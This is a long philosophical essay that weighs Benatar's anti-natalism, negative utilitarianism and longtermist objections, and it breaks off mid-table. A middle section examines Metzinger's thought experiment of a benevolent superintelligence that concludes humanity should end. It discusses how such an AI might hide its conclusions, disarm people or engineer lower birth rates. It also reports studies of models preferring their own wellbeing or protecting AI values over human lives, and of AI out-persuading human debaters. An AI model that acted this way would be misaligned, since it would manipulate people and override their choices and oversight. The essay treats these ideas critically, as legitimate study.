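Elizabeth Harman's explanation is that we have strong reasons to avoid causing suffering and much weaker reasons to cause good experiences. Draper (2023) objects in *Benatar and Beyond* that we have a far stronger reason to save a woman's life, and so give her several more decades of happiness, than to create somebody who would enjoy as many. Both acts cause good experiences, so Harman's distinction doesn't explain why the reason to save her is so much stronger. Benatar can say that the woman would lose something by dying,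 whereas a person who is never created loses nothing.

Boonin combines two principles. The first is that if a person would have had a good life, the absence of that person's pleasure is worse than its presence. The second is that it is wrong, other things equal, to make a choice that leaves some actual person worse off. A couple who create a miserable child violate the second principle because they make things worse for an actual child, but a couple who decline to create a happy child don't, because that child never exists. Boonin can therefore explain the first judgement without accepting that every birth is a harm.

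Benatar replies that a principle about wrongdoing doesn't explain the other three judgements, which concern reasons and regrets. If a missing happy life is worse than an actual one, as Boonin says, it should make sense to regret the missing life. Benatar also asks why we should adopt a rule against making things worse for actual people rather than one in favour of making things better for them. If the answer is that avoiding harm takes priority over giving benefits, he thinks Boonin has conceded the case, because every human life contains a great deal of harm.

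But that depends on how much priority harm gets. Someone who weights a unit of pain ten times as heavily as a unit of pleasure gives harm very high priority, but would still find the Lucky Child's life well worth creating, by a million units to a thousand. This argument supports Benatar's conclusion only if harm has nearly absolute priority or ordinary lives are very bad.

DeGrazia (2010), in *Is it wrong to impose the harms of human life?*, also argues against the asymmetry, which would allow any harm, however small, to make a life not worth starting. Rivka Weinberg explains the ordinary judgements more simply, by saying that we have obligations only to people who do or will exist. Benatar accuses her of applying this selectively. A happy child, if created, will exist too, so he sees no reason why its interests shouldn't count in favour of creating it.

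Benatar's account has the advantage that one principle covers all four judgements, whereas his critics often need several. But it conflicts with a fifth judgement that most people hold at least as firmly, that a very happy life is no misfortune for the person who lives it. An explanation that fitted the fifth judgement but only three of the other four might well be better overall. Benatar thinks we should distrust the fifth because optimism and the wish for children distort it. That could be true, but a critic could equally distrust our indifference to empty islands, since people aren't good at caring about anyone they can't picture.

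### Comparing a life with no life

Other critics doubt that the two columns of the table can be compared. Philosophy Now's *The Goodness of Existence* sets out their reasoning. Someone is worse off only if they are in a worse state than another they could have been in. Nobody can be in a state of never existing, so coming into existence can't make anyone worse off and can never be a harm.

This objection would also rule out a judgment that most of us would make: if a couple knew that their child would live for a year in constant agony, the child's own interests would be a reason not to conceive it. Benatar needs only that kind of comparison. He asks which outcome is preferable given the interests of the person in the first column, without imagining an unborn X somewhere enjoying the lack of pain.

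But once he allows the comparison, it's hard to see why it should work only for pain. Unusually, Draper accepts all four cells of the table but still denies the conclusion. She proposes that pain is bad unconditionally, whereas pleasure is good only if the person exists at some time. Suppose Jane would have an exceptionally happy life with some misery in it. By the standards that apply if Jane exists, her pleasure counts, and her life is better than none. By the standards that apply if she never exists, her pleasure has no value but her pain would still be bad, so never existing is better. Draper sees no reason to favour either set of standards, so she concludes that the two outcomes are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. If Jane's life would be mostly misery, never existing is better for her by both sets of standards.

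Benatar could reply that we should use only the standards the two outcomes share, which would leave just the pain. Draper grants that this would give him his conclusion. She rejects it because it contradicts the common-sense judgement about happy lives, so she too relies on that judgement.

An objection from Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, does more damage because it starts from something Benatar himself says. Consider three possible outcomes for a man called Csaba, with numbers for his wellbeing in two periods of life:

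| Outcome | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Never exists | – | – |
| Mild life | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed life | 5 | −1 |

The mild life contains no pain, so on Benatar's view it is neither better nor worse for Csaba than never existing. The mixed life seems better for him than the mild one, since a little suffering brings him much more happiness. But Benatar says the mixed life is worse than never existing, because it contains some pain. The mixed life can't be worse than never existing if it is better than a life that is just as good as never existing. To avoid the contradiction, he would apparently have to deny that anyone can be better off for accepting pain at one time for greater happiness at another, as people do when they train for a marathon. Brown, a philosopher at the University of Glasgow, derives a similarly dubious verdict from the same remark about painless lives.

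Mogensen traces the problem to the assumption that a bad thing plus a neutral thing must be bad overall. Benatar needs this assumption to get from the table to his conclusion, because he treats pain as a disadvantage of existing and pleasure as no advantage. But the example gives Benatar himself a strong reason to reject the assumption, even though it seems like simple arithmetic.

### Whether people misjudge their own lives

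The asymmetry could at most show that coming into existence is a harm, not that it is a large one. Benatar's argument for the size of the harm doesn't depend on the table and has three stages.

He begins with evidence that people are bad judges of how well their lives are going. Most of us remember pleasant experiences more readily than unpleasant ones and expect too much of the future. We also adapt, so our reported wellbeing falls after a disaster and then returns close to its earlier level, even if nothing has improved. And we compare ourselves with other people, so we tend to overlook any misfortune that everyone shares. He then lists the bad things that such judgements leave out, and concludes that life is much worse than people think. Finally, he argues that even someone who rejects all this should worry about the risk, and compares having children to a kind of Russian roulette in which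 the child suffers if the parents lose. Among other figures, he cites a report that more than 116 million Americans have pain that lasts for weeks or years.

Brooke Trisel objects that much of the psychological evidence comes from American undergraduates. Benatar cites reviews that found much the same bias in children, mill workers and people in other countries. Saul Smilansky argues that people's reports of happiness deserve great weight, much as their reports of pain do. Benatar agrees that people can't be wrong about whether they are in pain now, but thinks they can be wrong about how well their lives are going overall.

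Smilansky adds that people in countries with better conditions generally report more happiness, which suggests that the reports reflect something real. Benatar answers that this would also happen if everyone exaggerated. Suppose life in one country merits 3 out of 10 and life in another merits 5, and people in both add 3. They would report 6 and 8, which puts the countries in the right order but overstates how good life is in each.

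So the reports alone can't show that life is good. But an exaggerated report can still describe a good life, as when people say 9 and the truth is 7. Benatar therefore needs evidence of how large the error is, and the studies of bias mostly establish only its direction. Surveys about particular episodes of a day depend less on overall judgements, but they give him limited support. Daniel Kahneman, Alan Krueger and their colleagues found that Americans' strongest feeling was negative for roughly a fifth of their waking time. This doesn't suggest that their lives are mostly misery, although a count of hours gives little information about the rare weeks of terrible pain that worry Benatar most.

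Benatar also measures life against a very high standard. We want health, understanding and long lives, but we get illness, modest intelligence and less than a century. Trisel thinks it is unreasonable to judge people by conditions that the laws of nature rule out. Benatar compares his standard to marking an essay out of 100, which doesn't mean failing everyone who scores less. But his argument then depends on where he sets the pass mark. He suggests that perhaps only perfect lives are worth starting, but without the asymmetry he has no strong reason to set the mark that high.

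If better medicine ended most serious pain, as Amodei hopes AI will help it to do, the quality-of-life argument would become much weaker, but the asymmetry argument would be unaffected as long as every life still included some pain, however minor.

### Consent

Smilansky points out that people willingly take considerable risks in their own lives. Benatar replies that a child doesn't choose the risks of being born. In a 1999 paper, the American philosopher Seana Shiffrin made this lack of consent central to a different argument, which doesn't assume that life is bad on balance.

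Shiffrin distinguishes between preventing a greater harm and providing a pure benefit, meaning one that people are not badly off without. A rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm if that is the only way to save his life. But suppose a rich man wants to share his fortune with strangers on an island he can neither visit nor contact, so he drops gold bars from a plane. He takes care to avoid hitting anybody, but one bar breaks a man's arm. The victim keeps the gold and may be glad of it overall. Shiffrin still thinks the donor wronged him, because nobody may injure a person without consent merely to make him richer.

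Parents resemble the donor more than the rescuer. Their child would not have been in trouble if it had never been born, so they aren't saving it from something worse. They expose it to illness, grief and death to give it benefits it never asked for. Shiffrin doesn't conclude that all procreation is wrong, but she thinks it is never wholly innocent and that parents may owe compensation for some of the burdens. Benatar calls her argument "substantially anti-natalist".

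The donor couldn't reach the islander, but the islander already existed and could have given or refused consent if someone had reached him. A child who doesn't exist can do neither, and it isn't clear that a consent requirement makes sense when nobody could ever meet it. Parents also take risks with existing children for pleasure, as when they teach a six-year-old to ski. A defender of Shiffrin can fairly reply that a childhood without fun or adventure would itself be harmful, so the skiing partly prevents a harm. But this reply also shows how hard it can be to tell a pure benefit from the prevention of a harm.

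Gerald Harrison argues for anti-natalism from the premise that every duty needs a possible victim. In his view, parents who create a child break a duty not to cause suffering, and the child is the victim. If they don't create a child, their failure to promote pleasure has no victim, so there is no opposing duty to outweigh the first. A critic can accept both claims about duties and reply that the child's happiness may still cancel the complaint about suffering. If Jane loves her life, her happiness may justify the headaches that came with it, even if it gave her parents no duty to create her.

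### How extinction follows

If everyone acted on any of these arguments, there would be no more births, and humanity would die out with the people now alive, unless they could live forever. Benatar, who rejects killing, thinks this outcome would be better than our survival.

Several critics object that a life too bad to start must also be too bad to continue. Benatar argues that a life can be well worth continuing even though it wasn't worth starting, because people who already exist have a strong interest in going on living and those who never exist don't. DeGrazia questions how much this distinction matters, but it matches how people treat many lesser hardships. They might hesitate to impose such a hardship on a future child, but they would never value an existing person's life less because of it.

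The asymmetry gives less support than it seems to for the claim that a world without births would be better, because it concerns what is better for each possible person. Draper notes that Benatar sets aside the question of whether a happy life makes the world better. A defender of the total view could therefore accept Benatar's table and still think that extinction would be a great loss.

One could argue for extinction more directly, starting from the first of the four ordinary judgements. Suppose that adding a miserable life makes the world worse, while adding a happy one makes it neither better nor worse. Nils Holtug argued that it would then be better for humanity to end, because a few of the billions of future people would be miserable and the happiness of the others would not offset that misery.

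Mogensen shows with a small example why this doesn't follow. The numbers are again levels of wellbeing, this time over whole lives.

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody added | 5 | – | – |
| Two modest lives added | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| One bad and one very good life added | 5 | −1 | 5 |

The second outcome adds two lives worth living, so by assumption it is no worse than the first. The third has the same people as the second and looks better, since Csaba gains four and Beom-seok loses two. So the third can't be worse than the first, even though it adds a life not worth living. The happy life has somehow cancelled out the bad one, although adding a happy life doesn't by itself improve the world.

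This does little to support the case for human survival. Mogensen points out that if neutral lives can absorb bad things, they can also absorb good ones. Someone who holds the first judgement might then be unable to say that human survival would be better than extinction, even if every future life were good and people did wonderful things.

### Sparing the last generation

If births stopped suddenly, there would eventually be no younger workers to grow food, run power stations or nurse the old. According to Quillette's *The Anti-Natalist Paradox* (2018), Benatar accepts that the last people will "suffer much" unless the end comes quickly. He therefore considers a phased extinction, in which people keep having some children for a few generations so that the population shrinks gradually.

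On his own view each of those children suffers a serious harm, so the children's harm has to be smaller than the misery they prevent. A rough calculation shows how demanding this is. Suppose there are *N* people now, and each generation is a fraction *r* of the size of the one before. The number of extra people born before the end is

$$N(r+r^2+r^3+\dots)=\frac{Nr}{1-r}.$$

If each generation is half the size of the last, 8 billion people will have another 8 billion successors in total. Phasing then reduces harm only if it spares each person now alive more misery than a successor suffers in a lifetime. If each generation is a tenth of the size of the last, there are only about 0.9 billion successors, so phasing would need to spare each person now alive only about a ninth as much misery. But such a steep decline would also spare them less, because each young worker would have about ten older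 people to look after.

The calculation assumes that harms to different people add up. Someone who takes rights more seriously may object to creating a child as a future nurse, however many patients the child would help. Quillette complains that Benatar treats the last population as a single block, when the burden would fall most heavily on people who already lack the essentials. The complaint is reasonable, since rich countries could keep hiring carers from poor ones as long as there were young people to hire. Machines that could farm and nurse would reduce the last generation's suffering and weaken the case for creating people to prevent it.

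### Negative utilitarianism

Benatar's asymmetry discounts pleasure only when the person would otherwise never exist. Negative utilitarians go further, and the strictest say that only minimising suffering matters. The idea comes from the philosopher Karl Popper's remark that we should seek the least avoidable suffering for all, though he later disowned this reading.

In 1958 R. N. Smart made the objection that most people still associate with negative utilitarianism. He imagined a ruler with a weapon that could kill the whole human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would suffer at least a little if they went on living, so a negative utilitarian seems committed to using the weapon. Smart called a ruler who used it a "benevolent world-exploder", who on this theory would be the saviour of mankind. Knutsson notes that Ingemar Hedenius had made the argument in Swedish three years earlier,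 against his own form of consequentialism.

As Mogensen observes, killing only humans wouldn't necessarily reduce the total amount of suffering, because animals would remain. Strictly, the theory supports human extinction only as part of a painless end to all creatures that can suffer. Most people will find this an even stronger reason to reject the theory.

Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of happiness minus suffering, face a parallel objection. *How do most utilitarians feel about replacement thought experiments?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his example, which he calls Suboptimal Earth. Someone can kill all humans, or all sentient beings, and replace them with new ones, such as genetically modified creatures or sentient machines, which would make total wellbeing slightly higher. A traditional utilitarian seems committed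 to killing everyone in this case too. Knutsson argues that anyone who rejects negative utilitarianism because of Smart's weapon, but keeps the traditional version, has to explain why the replacement case is less of a problem. He doesn't claim that the case refutes traditional utilitarianism.

The usual explanations do little to distinguish traditional from negative utilitarianism here. A traditional utilitarian can say that a plan to kill and replace everyone would probably fail and cause great misery, but a negative utilitarian can say the same of a plan to destroy the world. Both can also defend strict rules against killing by arguing that such rules have good results. The best remaining difference is what follows the killing, since Suboptimal Earth ends with a populated world and Smart's case with an empty one. Someone could reasonably think the populated world better, but that would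 do little for the 8 billion people killed to bring it about. Knutsson's parallel therefore still applies to the killing, even if the outcomes differ in value.

Some versions of negative utilitarianism are milder. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) focuses on needs, including the need not to suffer, instead of pleasure and pain, in order to avoid a duty to end all sentient life. Mogensen says that few contemporary philosophers take negative utilitarianism seriously. The Center for Reducing Suffering, an advocacy group, disputes this in *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, which lists academics who have described their own views as close to the theory, including Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist. The disagreement is small, because many people who would never accept the strict theory still think that relieving agony matters more than adding to the pleasures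 of people who are already content.

People who hold such views mostly don't want anyone to bring about extinction. In a comment on *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong*, one reader points out that conflict and unsafe AI development make both extinction and vast new suffering more likely. Nobody has a weapon like Smart's, which was painless and certain to work. A negative utilitarian who had to choose between careful AI development and a reckless race would therefore have good reason to prefer the former.

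## Whether a benevolent superintelligence would choose human extinction

Benatar thinks people reject anti-natalism partly because optimism distorts their view of their own lives. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (2017), Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who works on consciousness, imagines an AI with a mind far superior to ours making a similar diagnosis. The AI is aligned and doesn't need our land or electricity. It wants the best for us, and it concludes that the best thing would be for no more of us to exist.

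### Metzinger's scenario

A superintelligence surpasses us in every field, including moral reasoning, and we accept it as an authority on ethics. It then reasons roughly like this:

1. Its makers gave it human values, which it fully respects. One of the highest is that all sentient beings should be as happy as possible.
2. The evidence shows that biological creatures almost never achieve a positive or even neutral balance over their lives.
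3. Suffering is more than joy with a minus sign, because it brings an urgent need for change and a feeling of losing control. People dimly sense this when they think it more urgent to help someone who is suffering than to make a happy person happier. So they implicitly value reducing suffering even more highly than increasing joy.
4. Nobody can suffer from their own non-existence.
5. Non-existence is therefore in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth.
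6. Humans can't see this because of "existence bias", an evolved drive to keep existing at almost any price.

The story ends with the AI deciding "to act benevolently", but Metzinger doesn't say what it does. He says anti-natalists generally wouldn't demand killing, so the natural reading is that the AI tries to end births.

Metzinger claims only that the scenario can be described without contradiction, and that a superior mind could therefore arrive at anti-natalism for purely ethical reasons. He doesn't predict this or give it a probability. A German version from December 2017, *Die mitfühlende Superintelligenz, die Böses schafft*, adds that the scenario is a possible solution to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no signs of other civilisations if advanced ones are common. This solution would work only if the benevolent AIs that ended those civilisations also remained undetectable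 or switched themselves off.

A benevolent superintelligence that chooses human extinction is conceivable, so an AI's benevolence wouldn't by itself guarantee our survival. But we can equally well conceive of one that finds most lives better than people think and recommends larger families, so conceivability gives us no reason to expect extinction rather than the opposite outcome.

### Counting and weighing

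Quillette's *Plenty of Room for AI-nxiety*, a 2018 commentary, finds the claim that suffering outweighs happiness the hardest of Metzinger's assumptions to prove. Part of the difficulty is that the claim combines a measurement with a weight. Suppose that somebody has *G* good hours and *B* bad hours, all equally intense, and that a bad hour counts *w* times as much as a good one. The balance of that life is

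$$G - wB.$$

A superintelligence could measure the good and bad in people's lives (*G* and *B*) far better than we can, but measuring someone's hours wouldn't reveal *w*, the weight to give the bad. If a fifth of someone's waking hours are bad, roughly as in the survey of Americans by Kahneman, Krueger and their colleagues, and the rest are good, the balance for every 100 hours is 80 − 20*w*, which is positive if *w* is 3 and negative if *w* is 5. Real hours differ greatly in intensity, so this isn't a serious estimate of how good American lives are, but it shows that changing *w* can change the verdict without any new facts.

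Metzinger leaves open whether the AI would give suffering absolute or only relative priority. If the priority is absolute, premise 2 is unnecessary, because a single bad hour would make a life worse than never existing, as it does for a strict negative utilitarian. If the priority is relative, the AI has to decide exactly how much more suffering counts than happiness, and the intuition in premise 3 doesn't settle that because it is about whom to help first. A doctor treats a man with a broken leg before a woman who wants to run faster, but doesn't assume that either would be better off unborn.

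Premise 4 is true, but nobody can enjoy non-existence either. The premise supports the conclusion only if the absence of joy is no loss, which is the disputed half of Benatar's asymmetry. The conclusion also covers *all* future beings, although premise 2 is only that good lives are very rare. A superintelligence might be able to predict which children would have good lives.

### Changing minds instead of ending births

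Metzinger accepts that premise 2 might be false, or that we might make it false. In his Scenario 2, meditation, new drugs or brain technology give people lives with a positive balance, perhaps with the AI's help. It might even lead us beyond the contrast between pleasure and pain, into a selfless state of "choiceless awareness". He objects that even if all 7.3 billion of us became "vegan Buddhas", wild animals would go on suffering. But they would also suffer if we died out, so their suffering gives the AI no reason to prefer human extinction to Scenario 2.

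An AI as capable as Metzinger's would therefore need some other reason to give up on improving our lives. One possible reason is that we would refuse its help. Metzinger predicts that humans would declare war on the anti-natalist AI, and probably on the AI in Scenario 2. In the German version, he adds that the AI would know about this danger beforehand. It would then have a motive to hide its conclusions or disarm us first, but doing either would hardly respect our interests in the way premise 1 describes.

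Some resistance to Scenario 2 would be reasonable. A mother who cares about her children and her unfinished novel could think selfless awareness would replace her rather than cure her. But the same technology might be used only to end chronic pain and severe depression, which many people would welcome. Most of them would find that much easier to accept than a world without children.

### What "do ethics" leaves open

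Gloor's *A reply to Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, published on the blog of the Center on Long-Term Risk, objects to how Metzinger sets up the scenario. Gloor thinks there are many reasons to put reducing suffering first and that the concept of existence bias has "substantial merit", but he doubts that there is a uniquely correct way to teach an AI ethics. The AI's makers would first have to decide what they meant by "ethics", and their decisions might determine what the AI concludes.

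If the AI learned from examples of good conduct, what it learned would depend on who picked and labelled them. If it inferred our values from what we actually choose (economists call these revealed preferences), it would never discover an existence bias, because it would treat our efforts to stay alive as evidence of what we value. It could instead work out what we would want if we were better informed and more principled, but people's values conflict, and there are many ways to resolve the conflicts.

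Imagine that Maria believes three things:

- Her life is good, and she is glad to have been born.
- An hour of severe pain matters more than ten pleasant hours.
- A life is good only if its pleasant hours outweigh its painful ones.

The AI uses perfect records to show Maria that her life is bad according to her second and third beliefs, so she has to give up one of her beliefs. Metzinger's AI would discard the first as a bias. A different AI could discard the second as an exaggeration, or the third because Maria cares about her daughter and her work as well as how she feels from hour to hour. Gloor also objects that a view based only on experience leaves out people's life goals. Any of these changes would make Maria's beliefs consistent. Greater intelligence helps to find the conflict, but it doesn't determine which belief she should give up.

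Gloor thinks the AI's makers would face a hard choice. They could forbid it in advance from treating the wish to exist as a mistake, but then it couldn't correct us if we were wrong, as people have often been about morality. Or they could leave the inquiry open and risk "progress" that had lost all connection with what anyone cares about.

He favours a cooperative project that aims for the broadest possible support, comparatively little suffering and safeguards against catastrophic failure. Requiring broad support would probably rule out universal anti-natalism, but a version of Scenario 2 could meet all three conditions. An anti-natalist could object that this too decides the matter in advance, because the people whose support counts already exist and mostly like existing. That's true, but every set of instructions favours some answers, and one that most people could accept is easier to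 defend than one they would go to war over.

### How language models choose between human lives

Premise 1 assumes that the AI has the values its makers intended. Language models already make choices that their makers presumably never intended. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to choose one outcome from each pair. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, then gave each outcome the utility score that best predicted the model's choices. These scores predicted the choices of larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled sets of three outcomes had circular preferences, where the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

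To compare lives, they varied the number *N* of people from a group *X* and fitted a curve:

$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X.$$

Two outcomes with the same score are worth the same to the model, so the curves give an exchange rate between them without anyone asking the model for one. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, about ten American lives had the same score as one Japanese life. The model's own wellbeing also scored higher than that of a middle-class American. The shape of the curve is odd too, because going from 1 life to 10 adds as much to the score as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

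Later experiments cast doubt on how much such numbers reveal. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five other models similar choices in five settings: writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and having no stated task. Broad rankings hardly changed. But for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the settings was 2.47 times the lowest, and human lives were among the outcomes whose ranking was least stable. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a death for deaths in six of seven world regions, but it did so for none when it had no stated task. A 2.47-fold change wouldn't remove a ten-to-one bias, though Trhlik and colleagues didn't test GPT-4o.

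Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model with consistent preferences should never pick a statement less often when it is made more attractive. GPT-5.4 met this standard across all seven versions in 41 per cent of cases, or 59 per cent when it could reason before answering. The test is strict, since one small dip counts as failure. The smaller GPT-5.4-Mini scored higher, at 74 per cent with reasoning, which counts against the idea that consistency simply increases with scale. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) argues that advanced models have a "crystallized value core", but also reports that their answers vary when someone repeats a question.

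None of these researchers asked a model whether humanity should continue, and choosing between sentences isn't the same as acting. The results matter here mainly because they support Gloor. Both the wording of a task and a model's training can change how it weighs lives. Mazeika and colleagues trained one model to make choices closer to those of a simulated citizens' assembly, and someone had to decide that it should imitate an assembly rather than some other group.

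### Existence bias

Metzinger describes existence bias as a readiness to do almost anything to prolong our own existence, and compares it to what the Buddha called the craving for existence. Staying alive is hard work for any organism, so organisms had to evolve a strong motive to do it. This plausibly explains why people fear death. But anti-natalists don't ask anyone to die, and a woman of 95 can want to keep living without ever having wanted children. To explain why people object to an end to births, Metzinger would need a further bias in favour of creating others. Such a bias can't be irresistible, given how far birth rates have already fallen.

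Philosophers call this kind of reasoning an evolutionary debunking argument. Evolution would have made us want to live whether or not our lives were good, so the wish to live is poor evidence that they are. But evolution would also have made us hate pain whether or not pain mattered morally, because animals that ignored burns lost limbs. It can even explain why pain and fear feel more urgent than pleasure, since an animal that is slow to escape a predator dies, while one that misses a meal usually gets another chance. So if an evolutionary origin discredits our wish to live, it also discredits premise 3.

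A defender of Metzinger's AI can answer that we don't infer that pain is bad from our urge to avoid it. We feel that it is bad, whatever caused the feeling. I can be wrong about whether my life as a whole is worth living, but I can hardly be wrong about whether this toothache is unpleasant. That is a good reason to treat judgments about a whole life differently from feelings of pain, but we feel the goodness of joy just as directly. The answer therefore supports counting both joy and pain, but not giving a bad hour five times the weight of a good one. Gloor mentions the philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who count both and suggest that there may be a strong symmetry between them.

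The AI could also dismiss every objection as existence bias while taking agreement as a sign that it is right. To avoid this, it would need independent evidence, for example that people judged life differently when the AI weakened the drive, and that they were then thinking more clearly rather than just feeling less. Metzinger himself says that even a detailed mathematical model of the drive wouldn't be enough without a convincing philosophical interpretation.

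He assumes that the AI has no such bias, because a fully rational system would end its own existence if it saw good reason to. But an AI that wanted to minimise suffering would have a reason to keep running while there was suffering left to reduce. Training can also produce a bias, much as evolution can. GPT-4o's apparent preference for its own wellbeing is weak evidence of this, because such choices vary so much with context, but it's enough that we would have to check whether the AI was impartial.

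### What moral expertise could be

If there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, a moral expert is someone who gets them right unusually often. An AI might then be right about extinction even if every human disagreed forever, but it's hard to see how we could tell. Doctors can check an AI's reading of a scan against a later biopsy, but in ethics we could test the AI only on questions whose answers we already trust, such as whether it is wrong to torture people for fun. Passing that test would be little evidence that the AI is right about whether humanity should continue.

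Metzinger rejects moral facts. He thinks normative sentences are neither true nor false, and that the AI only tries to make our intuitions consistent and find out what is in our best interest. Expertise of this kind is possible. *AI as IA* (2025) quotes a proposal by the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu for a moral AI adviser that would be better informed than any human expert we trust, and such an adviser could tell Maria a great deal that she doesn't know. But on Metzinger's view, premise 3 has to be a claim about what people value, not a discovery that suffering really matters more. If people still rejected it after careful thought, that would be evidence against it. The AI can predict that Maria would change her mind if she reflected without bias. The natural test is to let her reflect, and if she still disagrees, the AI has less claim to know her values better than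 she does.

### When to defer

Suppose the AI gives a long argument that nobody can follow. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks when we should trust an AI that outperforms human experts. One view is that its verdict should replace our own reasons altogether, because mixing in our poorer judgement only makes us less accurate. Lange worries that the AI's success will lead people to assume, perhaps wrongly, that it has considered everything. Someone who gives up their own reasons and gets only a bare verdict in return is also left with no understanding. He would count the verdict as one weighty reason among others. We should normally follow it, but hold back or think again in four cases:

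- The question lies outside the field in which the AI has proved itself.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making errors.
- An equally reliable authority disagrees.
- We know something that the AI has plausibly not considered.

Lange is concerned with factual questions such as medical diagnoses, but his conditions are useful here too. The first is a reason not to defer to the anti-natalist verdict, because nobody has validated an AI's judgement about whether a species should continue. The third may be another, since if Gloor is right, a second superintelligence with equally sensible instructions could reach the opposite conclusion. The fourth protects us least, because a superintelligence would presumably have considered any objection we could think of. Lange also wants deference to remain open to revision, which wouldn't be possible after extinction.

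Rejecting every surprising moral conclusion would also be a mistake. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) concludes that artificial moral assistants should expose people to correct and convincing moral reasoning. If an assistant makes our moral decisions for us, our own moral abilities may weaken. If it only holds us to principles we already accept, it can hardly improve those principles. Gloor similarly says that we might accept the AI's verdict if it could persuade us "without trickery", through arguments alone.

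### Whether persuaded people would be choosing

A superhuman persuader might convince us whether or not it was right. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at the University of Oxford, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and other institutions, compared current AI systems with skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

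The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to one of the groups of people.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Conversations with more checkable claims changed more minds, but inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell the two apart.

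These were opinions about policy, which are probably much easier to shift than the wish for a family. The AI's effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. In another of the experiments, an AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate to Save the Children, but about four and a half months later the researchers could detect no effect on a new donation. A single conversation with today's AI therefore wouldn't bring about decades of childlessness, but a superintelligence could talk to everyone every day.

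If an AI can convince most people of either side of a question, their agreement shows only which side the AI chose. People it talked out of having children would still, in one sense, be acting voluntarily, because nobody forced them and they could change their minds. But graver decisions require a higher standard of consent. A surgeon who overwhelms a patient with forty one-sided claims hasn't obtained proper consent, even if every claim is true. An AI that did the same to prospective parents would respect their choice in form only.

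Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest some safeguards. The AI could argue at human speed, against an equally capable AI on the other side, and then say nothing for a year. If people still agreed with it afterwards, their view would be more clearly their own. Most of the change in opinion the researchers measured would have failed that test. These safeguards would offer less protection against the "optimal social engineering" that Metzinger's AI also carries out. The AI could make people want fewer children by redesigning work, housing or customs, without giving them any arguments.

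The AI would also have to persuade almost everybody. If it convinced 99.9 per cent of the world's 8 billion people, the other 8 million could easily keep humanity going. To end humanity, the AI would have to convince them too or overrule them, and overruling them would make the extinction involuntary. People have never come close to agreeing unanimously on a contested moral question. If they suddenly did so on this one, the most likely explanation would be that the AI had used something other than good reasons.

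## The longtermist case that extinction would be a great loss

Suppose everybody decided to stop having children, without any trickery from an AI, and the last people died old and content. Most longtermists would still call this a catastrophe, because nearly all the people who could have lived never would. Step 4 of the argument compares a world without humans to the present one, but longtermists compare it to everything that might come later, which could be much larger and much better.

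### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see a greater difference between peace and the first war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was greater.

If only deaths count, most people are right. With 8 billion people alive, the 99 per cent war kills 7.92 billion, and the total war kills only 80 million more. But Parfit also counts the future. The Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history lasted a day, civilisation so far would take up less than half a second.

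Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, such as Sidgwick, would regret the vast loss of possible happiness. Others think the mere sum of happiness has little value but care about science, art and moral progress, which Sidgwick called "ideal goods". They would regret that the highest achievements had never happened.

The comparison assumes that the survivors of the 99 per cent war recover. Let *F* be the number of people who could live in the future and *p* the chance that the survivors rebuild a lasting civilisation. If an early death and an unlived life count equally, the expected losses in billions are:

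- from peace to the 99 per cent war: $7.92 + (1-p)F$
- from the 99 per cent war to the total war: $0.08 + pF$

If *F* is in the trillions, the second loss is greater only if *p* is at least slightly more than half. Someone who expected the survivors to starve could therefore share all of Parfit's values and still think the first loss greater. On that view, the 99 per cent war would be much worse than it looks, and extinction would be just as bad as before.

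### Counting the people who would never live

The astronomer Carl Sagan (1983) put a number on *F* in an essay about nuclear winter. Some people had argued that the death of everyone was only about ten times as bad as the death of several hundred million. Sagan replied that anyone who insisted on numbers should include the people who would never be born. He assumed that the population stays constant, that people live for about 100 years and that humanity lasts for 10 million years, which he took to be typical of a successful species. With roughly 5 billion people alive at any time, this gives

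$$\frac{5\times10^{9}\times10^{7}}{100}=5\times10^{14},$$

or 500 trillion people. That is a million times as many as would die in a war that killed 500 million.

Bostrom's estimates, from a 2013 paper, are even larger. The table converts the last two from years of life into lives of 100 years.

| Estimate | What it assumes | Future lives |
|---|---|---|
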